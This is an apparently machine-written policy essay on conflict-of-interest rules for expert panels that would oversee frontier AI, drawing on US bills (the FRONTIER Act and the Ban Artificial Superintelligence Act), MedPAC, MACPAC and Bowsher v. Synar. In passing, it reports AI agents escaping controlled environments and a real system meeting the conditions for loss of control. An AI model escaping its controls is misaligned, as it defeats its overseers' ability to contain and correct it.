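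Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio is also one of the sixty members of the EU panel, which took up the same incidents three weeks later. His declared interests are listed in the Commission's public file, but as of July 2026 the UN had published nothing comparable.

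## American AI bills: advisory boards, auditors and the Comptroller General

No American bill appears to give the Comptroller General, or a state or city auditor, a technical panel on advanced AI. A little-known state bill may do so, but the prominent proposals bring in outside expertise in other ways. Some would attach experts to a department that regulates AI directly, and others would require developers to hire private firms to check their work. One federal bill would also require the Comptroller General to report every year on whether those firms are independent, but without a panel to help.

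In the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–24), S. 1356 would have put the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), on a government advisory body on AI with the heads of several departments and six to ten outsiders, some of them from industry. If the government had followed the body's advice, GAO might later have had to audit a programme that its own head had helped design. S. 3312, from the same Congress, would have kept GAO in its usual role and had the Comptroller General study barriers and best practices in using AI. Neither bill became law.

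A more recent proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have the government employ its experts. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the bill's two main mechanisms are requiring developers to publish reports validated by independent third parties, and funding technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, who could check the auditors' results. Salaried staff have no second employer to please, which removes the most common conflict of interest. But the government has to compete with developers' salaries, and staff who work with companies every week may come to share those companies' views.

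### The board in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI systems that surpass people in every area or that could overthrow a government, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or shut it down.

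An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would advise the department. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, describes the board as "comprised of experts on artificial intelligence to provide independent scientific and technical advice". "Independent" describes the advice, and the summary does not specify how many members the board would have, who would appoint them, how long they would serve or which ties would disqualify them. A press release issued three weeks earlier by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the same description. Any eligibility rules would be in the full text of the bill.

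When they introduced the bill, the sponsors promised that "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" would advise the department, according to the release reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Knowledge is a different standard from independence. If the department chose advisers purely for their knowledge, it would probably appoint several current or former employees of developers. It would have to accept members who know the models less well if it insisted on independence.

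Even if the bill has no conflict rules, the board would be better protected than a panel attached to the Comptroller General. Because it would advise an executive department, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would require a fair balance of viewpoints. The criminal conflict-of-interest law, section 208, would also apply to members who served as special government employees. Approval of one company's model is clearly a "particular matter", so a member who owned that company's shares could not advise on it without a waiver. But section 208 would not exclude a researcher who had just left a developer and sold her shares.

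The board's advice could have severe consequences. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. Much would therefore depend on which models count as superintelligent, and two documents describing the bill define this differently. The one-page summary includes any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, while the release the sponsors issued when they introduced the bill requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. A model that equalled people at many kinds of work without surpassing them would meet only the first definition.

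Experts could honestly disagree about such a model, so a conflict of interest could sway a member's judgment. A member's shares in the developer could lose most of their value if the board advised that the model was superintelligent, and a laboratory that depends on the developer's computing credits would lose them if the company closed.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support complicates the case for barring developers' employees from the board, because the rule would exclude both of them even though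 neither seems inclined to go easy on the industry.

It would still be a mistake to exempt employees who hold critical views. The department would have to examine candidates' opinions to decide who qualified, and could easily use that power to choose people who agreed with it. An employee who favours a ban in general may also find it much harder to condemn a model her own team built. It would be better to invite such employees to give evidence to the board without giving them a vote.

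### Two kinds of outside reviewer in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, would give oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and rely heavily on private reviewers. It contains no ban and creates no new department. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

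The bill would create two kinds of reviewer. A compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. The largest developers would need both.

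| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years |
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Federal licence | No | Yes |
| Independence rule | Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
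| Payment | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The developer hires the IVO, and the bill has no rule on fees |
| Conflicts of staff | The report describes them | The lead partner certifies that the IVO has none |

The bill's independence rules are more specific for compliance auditors than for IVOs, because it leaves most of the IVO rules to the Under Secretary. Yet detailed rules seem more important for IVOs. A compliance auditor can check from documents whether a promised test took place, but an IVO has to judge whether the test was good enough, and bias is easier to hide in a judgement about quality.

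The bill bans financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor, but its next sentence allows the developer to pay for the audit. The ban must therefore be aimed at other interests, such as shares or loans, even though an auditor that earns half its income from one developer has a financial interest in that company in the ordinary sense. The ban applies to the audit firm and probably not to its employees. An employee who owned $200,000 of the developer's stock would not clearly break the rule, although the audit report would have to mention her conflict.

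The audit report must include the firm's procedures for handling conflicts of interest and any conflicts its staff have. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. Redactions are for trade secrets, security and similar purposes, so a company would struggle to justify removing a line about an auditor's shareholding. Readers could therefore learn about a conflict even if nobody had prevented it. The bill has no look-back period for auditors, so a firm could send a former employee of the developer to audit her old team.

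### What a ban on result-based fees prevents

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not make a compliance auditor's payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. This bans the crudest arrangement, a bonus for a favourable report. The rule costs little to follow and leaves the companies that create the risk paying for the audits. Otherwise, taxpayers would have to fund audits of some of the richest companies in the world, and an annual appropriation could disappear whenever Congress lost interest.

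An auditor paid a fixed fee still wants to be hired again. Suppose a firm charges $3 million for a yearly audit, whatever it finds. If a harsh report in the first year loses it the contract for the next four, it loses $12 million in fees. A lawyer could not prove that the fee depended on the result, but the firm's managers can foresee the loss. The risk of a lenient report is greater when the firm has few other clients or hopes to sell the developer other services.

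Financial audits raise the same problem, because companies pay for their own. US law has several further rules to address this, including one that makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years. The FRONTIER Act does not require AI auditors to rotate their staff, or developers to explain why they replaced an auditor. If developers had to report each dismissal and the reasons for it, the Under Secretary could at least see a pattern of companies dropping strict auditors.

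The bill bans result-based fees for ordinary audits but not for IVO reviews. A very large developer must "retain" an IVO, which presumably means paying it, but section 5 has no rule on how. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could easily ban result-based fees there, and probably would. Still, the drafters had more reason to put the ban in the statute for IVO reviews, which matter most, than for ordinary audits.

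### Independence from the industry that pays

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue the licensing rules. The rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and to audit their own personnel and leadership, "to ensure adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The Under Secretary may license an applicant only after finding that it has demonstrated this independence, and must revoke the licence if a later change compromises it. Subcontractors must meet the same conflict rules for the work they do, so an IVO could not avoid the rules by outsourcing a test.

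Requiring independence from the entire AI industry could exclude a firm that sells software to one AI company and wants to review another, which a ban on ties to the client alone would not do. But the bill does not define the AI industry or say how much independence is "adequate". An Under Secretary could claim to be following the statute while excluding any organisation that has accepted a developer's computing credits in the past five years, and so could a successor who allowed shareholdings as long as they were declared.

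Taken literally, the standard would also disqualify every working IVO. An applicant with no clients can show that it takes no money from AI companies, but once licensed, its main customers will be the few developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. If industry fees destroy independence, its first contract is a change that requires revoking the licence. The rules would have to distinguish fees for reviews from other money, and perhaps limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer. With so few customers, even a limit of a third might be hard to meet.

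Research organisations that already test models, such as METR, would be a hard case here, as they are for the EU panel. The Under Secretary's rules would need to settle whether past unpaid cooperation with a developer counts as a tie.

Several other parts of the bill encourage IVOs to be candid. An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot see the final version first and bargain over it. A compliance audit, by contrast, reaches the government through the developer, already redacted. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to suspend work on the model.

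The bill also gives IVOs a right to see unredacted records and to question staff. This may do more for independence than some of the conflict rules, because evaluators who have access only at a company's invitation have to worry about being invited back, even if they take no fee. Under the bill, a very large developer that refused timely access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

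The strongest deterrent to lenient reviews is the risk that the IVO will lose its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer ignored them. This gives the IVO a good reason to document problems, but it may also encourage defensive reports with so many recommendations that the important ones are hard to find.

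The standard leaves much to opinion. Mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing the likelihood and size of each. An IVO therefore has to estimate benefits as well as dangers. Two competent reviewers could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because only one expects the model to speed up medical research. A reviewer who depends on the developer's business will find the optimistic estimate easier to accept, and nobody could prove her wrong.

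Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be guilty of it. The sponsors may have feared, reasonably, that no firm would take the work if one disaster could bankrupt it, but the immunity leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only person who can punish a careless IVO.

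The conflict would be smaller if the Under Secretary collected a fee from each very large developer, chose its IVO and paid the IVO from the proceeds. The bill already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of a federal register. Extending these fees to reviews would spare taxpayers the expense and stop developers from picking a lenient reviewer. But the IVO would then have a reason to please the Under Secretary, which could be a problem if the administration wanted a particular model released.

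### Expert panels on licences

The FRONTIER Act's closest equivalent to a technical panel appears in a single clause about licensing. The Under Secretary's rules must include procedures for forming expert panels on "one or more specific catastrophic risks", which would advise on granting and revoking IVO licences. There could be separate panels for biological weapons and cyberattacks, for instance. The bill does not specify the number of members, their qualifications or their terms, and its conflict-of-interest provisions are written for IVOs and auditors.

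An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that lists the benchmarks and methods it will use, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. Commerce Department officials would probably follow such a panel on these technical points, so its members would in effect decide how hard the tests are for the whole industry.

A developer's employee on the panel could favour applicants with lenient tests. Members could also have conflicts unrelated to developers. A biosecurity researcher whose institute is applying for a licence would be judging her competitors, and might find fault with a rigorous rival. Another member might hope for a job at the IVO whose application she supports. A rule copied from the EU's, which concerns jobs and contracts with AI providers, would not cover either conflict. The panel's rules would also have to treat IVOs and applicants as interested parties.

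Federal law would give some protection here, as it would for the board in the Sanders and Casar bill. The panels would advise an executive official, and a decision on one applicant's licence is a particular matter, so Section 208 would stop a member from advising on her own employer's application unless she had a waiver. It would stop her from advising on a rival's application only if her employer stood to gain or lose directly enough from the outcome. Recusal could work well because the panels would deal with one application at a time, but a panel of five specialists in a narrow field might have too few members left if three institutes applied at once.

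### The Comptroller General's annual report

Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act requires the Comptroller General to report every year to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The report must cover the number of licensed IVOs, whether they can meet demand, and what prevents new ones from entering the market. It must also evaluate IVOs' independence from the AI industry, identify any threats to it, and recommend changes.

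GAO is well suited to much of this work. Its staff don't need machine learning expertise to add up an IVO's income from each developer, count the employees who came from AI companies, or check whether the IVO carried out its self-audits. GAO is also a valuable external check because it neither licenses nor pays IVOs, whereas the Under Secretary would be reluctant to admit that a federally licensed firm had been captured.

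It is harder to tell whether industry ties have affected the work. Suppose an IVO with diversified finances and complete staff declarations has reviewed three developers for two years and found all of them adequate every time. The developers may be careful, or the IVO may have chosen tests that its clients were sure to pass. To find out, someone has to read the tests and judge whether a competent reviewer would have chosen them. GAO would need outside advice to do this, but section 7 gives it no panel, extra money or special hiring power.

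Access to records would be a further obstacle. The bill lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see unredacted reports and supporting material on request, but does not mention the Comptroller General. GAO can normally ask a federal department for its records, so it should be able to read the reports that IVOs have sent to Commerce. But it would have no clear right to see an IVO's working papers, which may be the only record of a discarded test or a softened conclusion.

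GAO's first study of the market is due within a year of enactment. But a very large developer need not hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work, and the licensing rules may take 180 days. Unless Commerce works much faster than the bill requires, GAO would submit the study about six months before anyone had to buy a review. GAO could describe the applicants and the rules, but would have few, if any, completed reviews to examine.

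An amendment could add a small panel to section 7 without changing the rest of the bill. Each year, the panel would read a sample of IVO reports and tell the Comptroller General whether the methods were sound. The amendment would need to bar anyone with current income from an IVO or a frontier developer. This would probably exclude many safety specialists who avoid working for developers, because they work instead for evaluation organisations, which are the most likely applicants for licences. The Comptroller General might have to rely on university researchers and retired specialists, or allow an evaluator to serve if she stayed out of every discussion of her employer and its direct competitors.

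### State and city auditors

States and cities also have auditors, and some already examine AI. In 2023, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in New York City's agencies. Three years later, his office found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). These audits cover how a government manages the AI it uses, which an auditor can examine without a technical panel.

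New York City legislators have created one AI office and proposed another, neither of them linked to an auditor. In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) passed the GUARD Act, a package that creates an office to oversee the city's own AI systems, minimum standards for their use and a public directory of the systems the office has reviewed. A separate bill from May 2026, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (New York City Council, 2026), would place another AI office in the consumer protection department. The head of that department would appoint the office's director, who would mainly handle complaints from the public.

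All 51 council members also held a hearing in October 2026 on a broader package on advanced AI. One bill would forbid companies to sell or deploy certain models in the city unless a third party had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, the validation would cover performance, privacy, unequal effects on different groups, and safety, and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $25,000. As with IVOs, the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on who counts as a third party. A validator chosen and paid by the seller would have the same reason to be lenient, and a city has less money than the federal government to check its work.

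California's legislature went further in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, an advanced AI bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so the board never had any members and its rules were never tested.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states and cities from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A state could still create a technical panel for its own auditor, because a panel by itself imposes no obligation on developers. But a law requiring developers to give that panel access to their models or test results would probably be invalid where it concerned catastrophic risk, because the bill's ban expressly covers access to models, training data and evaluation results. The safety part of New York City's validation bill could be invalid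 for the same reason.

A state auditor's panel would then depend largely on what companies publish or agree to share. The bill would let state attorneys general, but not state auditors, opt in to receive IVO reports. The panel would need the attorney general to share those reports, which federal confidentiality rules might prevent. Voluntary access would again depend on developers' goodwill, since a developer could stop cooperating after a critical report.

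### When the bills lapse

Any federal bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it starts again in committee under a new number. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create the proposed department and its advisory board, was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress whose members had struggled to agree even on milder AI rules.

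The FRONTIER Act is less sweeping. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But President Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight. Unless Congress enacts the bill before January, the licensing scheme, the expert panels, the Comptroller General's annual report and the proposed limit on state and city laws will all lapse. The New York City Council's current session runs until 2029, so its members could still add a panel for the city comptroller to the city's package of bills.

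## The Medicare commission appointed by the Comptroller General

No prominent AI bill asks the Comptroller General to appoint an expert panel, but Congress has relied on that officer to choose health care experts since 1997. That year it created the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) to advise it on what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, should pay hospitals, doctors and private insurers. MedPAC cannot change payments itself, though *This Tiny Agency Carries Big Sway on Medicare Policy* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026) describes it as highly influential. Some of its members work for organisations that Medicare pays.

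### A cap instead of a bar

Under the U.S. Code section *Medicare Payment Advisory Commission*, the Comptroller General appoints 17 members to staggered three-year terms and picks the chair and vice-chair. The members must include nationally recognised experts in fields such as health economics, actuarial science, hospital management and medicine. They must also include employers, insurers, researchers, specialists in drug benefits, and representatives of consumers and the elderly, with a balance of urban and rural members.

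Several of those categories almost guarantee a conflict of interest. An insurer's executive, for example, has a stake in what Medicare pays insurers. The statute says that people "directly involved in the provision, or management of the delivery" of Medicare services may not form a majority, so they can hold at most eight of the 17 seats. A strict eligibility bar would exclude them all.

The cap is based on members' occupations, not their financial interests. A practising surgeon counts towards it, but a professor who owns a million dollars of hospital shares probably does not, and neither does a hospital executive who retired last month. Congress defined the capped group slightly more broadly for a committee on new ways of paying doctors, whose 11 members the Comptroller General also appoints. According to GAO's *Health Care Advisory Committees*, no more than five of them may be providers,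 suppliers or their representatives, so an employee of a doctors' association who treats no patients would count.

A cap probably works better in health care than it would in AI. Hospitals, doctors and insurers compete for the same Medicare money, so eight interested members will often disagree among themselves. Frontier developers compete too, but they may all prefer lighter testing. If four of the nine members of an AI panel worked for developers, they would need only one more vote to weaken a recommendation on testing. That vote might come from an academic whose laboratory relies on donated computing credits, and a cap worded like MedPAC's would not count her as interested. A cap for an AI panel should at least count everyone with current income or research support from a developer, and it should probably limit them to well below half of the seats.

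Congress has nonetheless put technology companies on a panel that GAO helps to appoint. The Comptroller General chooses at least 14 members of a committee on health information technology, and the law requires the membership to reflect the developers of that technology as well as doctors, patients and privacy experts. Including the companies makes sense because the committee recommends technical standards that their products have to meet. That reason would not apply to an auditor's panel, which would be judging the companies' own work.

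### Public disclosure and recorded votes

The statute requires the Comptroller General to set up a system for MedPAC's members to publicly disclose "financial and other potential conflicts of interest". Since 2004, the federal financial disclosure law has also applied to them as if they were employees of Congress. The section has no look-back period, funding bar or recusal rule.

The law requires every member to vote on each recommendation in the commission's main annual reports, which must list the votes by name. Congress added this requirement in 2000. Together with public disclosure, the recorded votes let readers check whether a hospital executive voted to raise hospital payments. Neither rule reveals what members told staff during drafting, but recording votes by name costs nothing and makes self-interest harder to hide.

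The Comptroller General also appoints a similar commission for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. AJMC's *GOP Raises Conflict of Interest Questions About Medicaid Commission* reports that two Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives complained that this commission, the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), lacked a "sufficient" conflict policy. They also asked GAO how it evaluated candidates. MACPAC's *Final Response on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2016) reports that the commission's members unanimously adopted a set of rules that May.

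MACPAC's *Policy on Commissioner Conflicts of Interest* (2016) distinguishes professional bias from financial bias. It treats professional bias as "inevitable and integral" to such commissions, because members argue openly and balance one another, but it describes financial bias as less visible and serving no purpose. This is a good defence of a mixed membership, although the two kinds of bias are hard to separate when a member earns her salary from her profession.

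Members file a public form on their finances and a confidential one on advocacy, politics and lawsuits. They must report material changes within 30 days. Before each vote on a recommendation, a committee of five to seven commissioners reviews the following interests:

- shares worth more than $50,000, not counting mutual funds and similar investments
- gifts worth more than $5,000 from one source in the past year
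- earned income of more than $50,000 from one source in the past year
- a post as director or officer, paid or unpaid

Even these ties prompt a review only if the vote would affect the company or other body "particularly, directly, predictably, and significantly". The word "particularly" exempts most of the cases that matter. In the policy's example, a commissioner sits on the board of a hospital that receives extra payments for treating many poor patients. She would ordinarily have no reviewable interest in a vote to cut those payments, because the cut would affect all such hospitals alike.

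On an AI panel, the wording of the MACPAC policy would let a member with $500,000 of shares in one developer vote on whether every developer must accept outside testing, because the vote would not single out that developer. A drafter who borrowed the policy would have to delete the word that creates this exception or add a rule for industries with only a few firms.

The committee's advice is not binding either. A commissioner with a confirmed conflict must disclose it at the meeting but decides for herself whether to step aside, and the procedure covers only votes, not the discussion before them. The policy is stricter about politics, forbidding commissioners to work for a political campaign or to join a lawsuit about a federal health programme in which a house of Congress is a party. MACPAC's members evidently thought open partisanship would damage their standing with Congress more than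 a disclosed shareholding would.

### How GAO fills the seats

GAO advertises MedPAC vacancies every year. For terms starting in May 2026, it published a notice on 9 January and took nominations and CVs until 6 February, according to PolicyRisk's *GAO Opens Nominations for Medicare Payment Advisory Commission Spots* (2026). It then vetted and interviewed candidates and asked the relevant congressional committees about their priorities.

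Interest groups help nominate members. The American Hospital Association nominated two people who joined the commission for terms ending in April 2021, one of them jointly with the health insurers' association. This is legitimate in a system meant to represent hospitals and insurers. For an AI panel that is supposed to be independent of developers, GAO would need to publish who nominated each member.

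GAO (2026) announced its choices on 22 May, three weeks after the new terms began. The delay did no harm because the statute lets members stay until their successors take office. GAO gave five people, less than a third of the commission, terms ending in April 2029, so MedPAC avoids the mass departure that the National AI Advisory Committee faced in 2025.

The commission's new leaders show how capping the number of members with industry ties differs from barring them. The chair, Amol Navathe, is a professor and practising doctor who has served on the boards of two organisations that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The vice-chair, Gregory Poulsen, is a senior vice-president of a hospital system and helped it to offer such a plan. GAO disclosed these ties in its press release. A rule against current employees of interested companies would exclude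 Poulsen, and a long enough look-back period would exclude Navathe too.

### Complaints about balance

Rural groups have complained for years that MedPAC has too few rural members. The statute requires only "a balance between urban and rural representatives", although the National Rural Health Association's *House Leadership Strips Rural Provision from Final Health Reform Bill* (2009) described proportional rural representation as an existing legal duty. A 2007 bill with 58 cosponsors, summarised in ProPublica's *MedPAC Rural Representation Act* (2007), would have required the rural share of seats to be at least as large as the rural share of Medicare patients. In 2009 a House committee adopted a similar amendment, but party leaders dropped it. Representative Greg Walden and four colleagues tried again in a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2011), but the statute still has the old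 wording.

Manufacturers also wanted seats. The Gray Sheet's *MEDPAC* reported on a 1999 Senate bill that would have enlarged the commission from 17 to 19 members and added experts in making and distributing medical goods. The commission still has 17 members. Once a law reserves seats for interested groups, every group without one can argue for one. If an AI panel had a seat for developers, chipmakers and cloud companies would soon ask for seats too.

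The sharpest recent criticism of MedPAC concerns partisanship. In its 2026 report, MedPAC estimated that the government would pay 14% more for people in Medicare Advantage than it would for the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. HealthLeaders reported that insurer-backed groups attacked MedPAC's work and endorsed a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that called for Congress to defund it. Langer claimed in *MedPAC’s War On Medicare Advantage* that a "substantial share" of commissioners and staff have Democratic ties, but gave no figures. One commissioner also feared that the body appeared to be "hijacked for partisan political aims", as Kelly reported in *MedPAC Member Says MA Report Smacks of ‘Attack Journalism’*.

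Langer's stronger point is that the estimate depends on contested assumptions about how sick each group of patients is. Political leanings could affect the choice of assumptions without anyone breaking a conflict rule. But the membership doesn't look especially hostile to private insurance. Besides Navathe and Poulsen, the 2026 appointments included Benedic Ippolito, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank.

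GAO maintains that its appointments reflect the range of expertise and perspectives that the law requires. That answer is too general to settle the argument, and a table showing which statutory category each member fills would help. MedPAC's leaders have mostly defended its methods and openness. Navathe defended the estimate at an insurance lobby's event in September 2026 (Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). MedPAC (2026) told a member of Congress in a letter that its staff had met with 120 outside groups in 2024 and that it posts a transcript of each public meeting within three business days.

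Critics can also weaken the commission by getting its instructions changed. The same insurer-backed groups supported legislation to dictate how MedPAC's staff do their research. *Comments on the Apples to Apples Comparison Act of 2025* (Millman, 2026) reported a health policy scholar's warning that one bill would undermine the commission's ability to do independent analysis. Congress can also withhold money. GAO appointed 15 people to a commission on the health workforce in September 2010, but Congress never funded it, and it has never met. MedPAC's appropriation is separate from GAO's, so at least GAO cannot cut it.

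Despite these disputes, critics can check whether MedPAC complies with its cap by counting members. In 2026 the health department formed an 18-member advisory committee, and two Democratic senators objected that most members were executives of, or investors in, companies that stood to benefit from its advice, according to EIN Presswire's *Merkley, Wyden Demand Answers from Kennedy, Oz*. The senators had to rely on the general requirement of balanced membership, which is much easier to dispute. MedPAC's wording would not have fully solved the problem, because it does not count investors.

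### The Comptroller General's own position

The official who appoints the panel also needs some independence. The President appoints the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, to a single 15-year term. When the post is vacant, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people, though the President need not choose one of them. Because the term is long and the Comptroller General cannot be reappointed, he or she has little to gain from pleasing a particular President or Congress.

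A vacancy in the Comptroller General's office weakens this protection. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and the acting Comptroller General, Orice Williams Brown, chose MedPAC's new chair the following May. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid appointments that would annoy the White House or the Senate. A panel's statute could reduce this risk by requiring an acting head to choose from a scientific body's shortlist.

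Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and it must rest on one of several listed grounds, such as permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress has never used this removal power, but the power determines what the Comptroller General, and therefore a panel alongside the office, may do.

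### Bowsher v. Synar

In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed that year's limit, budget officials estimated the gap and the cuts needed to close it. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures and reported the required cuts, programme by programme, to the President, who had to order exactly those cuts.

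The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion reasoned that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who executes the laws, except by impeachment. Congress had kept such a power over the Comptroller General, so he could not do executive work. Deciding on cuts that the President must carry out was executive work because it meant interpreting a law and applying it to facts.

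Justice White argued in dissent that there was no real danger of the Comptroller General being subservient to Congress, which had never removed one and could do so only for stated causes, usually with the President's agreement. His description of the office is fair, but the majority was more concerned with what an officer might do to avoid removal. It thought terms such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to let Congress remove an officer over many disagreements.

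Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed with the result for a different reason. He regarded the Comptroller General as an agent of Congress, and Congress cannot use an agent to make policy that binds the nation. It has to pass a bill through both houses and present it to the President. On that view, deleting the removal power would not solve the constitutional problem while the office still worked for Congress.

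For an AI panel, this rules out a clause requiring the Commerce Secretary to suspend any model that the Comptroller General, on the panel's advice, certifies as dangerous. Like the President under the 1985 Act, the Secretary would be carrying out a decision made by a legislative officer. Calling the certificate a report would not help, since the Comptroller General's budget findings were also in a report.

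The panel can still inform a report to Congress that calls a developer's tests inadequate and recommends suspension. Congress may then hold hearings or legislate, and the Secretary may decide to act under her own powers. A law could probably also require her to respond to the recommendation within 60 days and give reasons, because the decision would still be hers. The 1985 Act had a similar fallback. If the courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, the budget report would go to Congress, which could put the cuts into a resolution and send it to the President.

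It is less clear whether GAO could be allowed to briefly pause a model's release while reviewing it. After *Bowsher*, a federal appeals court in *Ameron v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1986) upheld a law under which agencies must usually pause a contract while the Comptroller General considers a rival bidder's complaint. Someone might defend a pause on a model's release by analogy. But the contract law delays the government's own purchases and lets the agency override the pause in urgent cases, whereas a pause on a model's release would restrict a private company.

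If Congress wants experts to make binding decisions, it has to place them elsewhere. It tried this for Medicare in 2010 by creating the Independent Payment Advisory Board, whose proposals to cut spending would take effect unless Congress stepped in. The President, not the Comptroller General, would have appointed its members, with the Senate's consent. The board also had a stricter rule on outside ties, which barred members from holding any other job. No President ever filled the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

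### Where GAO gets technical advice now

GAO has more in-house technical knowledge than most audit offices. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, whose scientists and engineers assess new technologies for Congress and help other GAO staff with audits. The team can explain how a model works or assess whether a test measures what its designers claim, but it also covers subjects as varied as vaccines and nuclear weapons. An AI panel would need to work with these specialists, who could prepare its papers and turn its advice into audit questions.

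GAO brings in outsiders for particular projects, often with help from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its 2021 framework for auditing AI grew out of a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits. GAO also has a standing group of outside advisers on science and technology, the Polaris Council, which it set up itself and could presumably change or end without Congress's approval.

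The conflict rules for these experts are flexible. When GAO convenes a meeting for a technology assessment, it normally asks participants to declare current financial and other interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. It then considers whether the group is suitably balanced. An engineer at a frontier developer can therefore take part if GAO knows about the job and has invited people with other views.

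This is reasonable for a meeting that lasts a day or two. The experts speak as individuals, they do not need to agree, and GAO's staff write the report. A standing panel that sees confidential test results and advises on the same few companies year after year has far more influence, and its members have more to offer a developer who wants to hire them.

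## The nuclear waste board that excludes the department's employees and contractors

GAO picks its own outside advisers and lets people with conflicts of interest take part in its expert meetings. Congress set stricter rules for outside review of the government's nuclear waste plans. The Department of Energy must dispose of spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste, and it also runs or pays for research on whether its plans will work. In 1987 Congress created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board to judge the scientific and technical quality of that work and report to Congress and the Secretary of Energy. By law, the department has no part in choosing the Board's members, and its employees cannot be candidates. An AI panel would face a similar situation, because developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own models.

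### Nomination by a scientific academy

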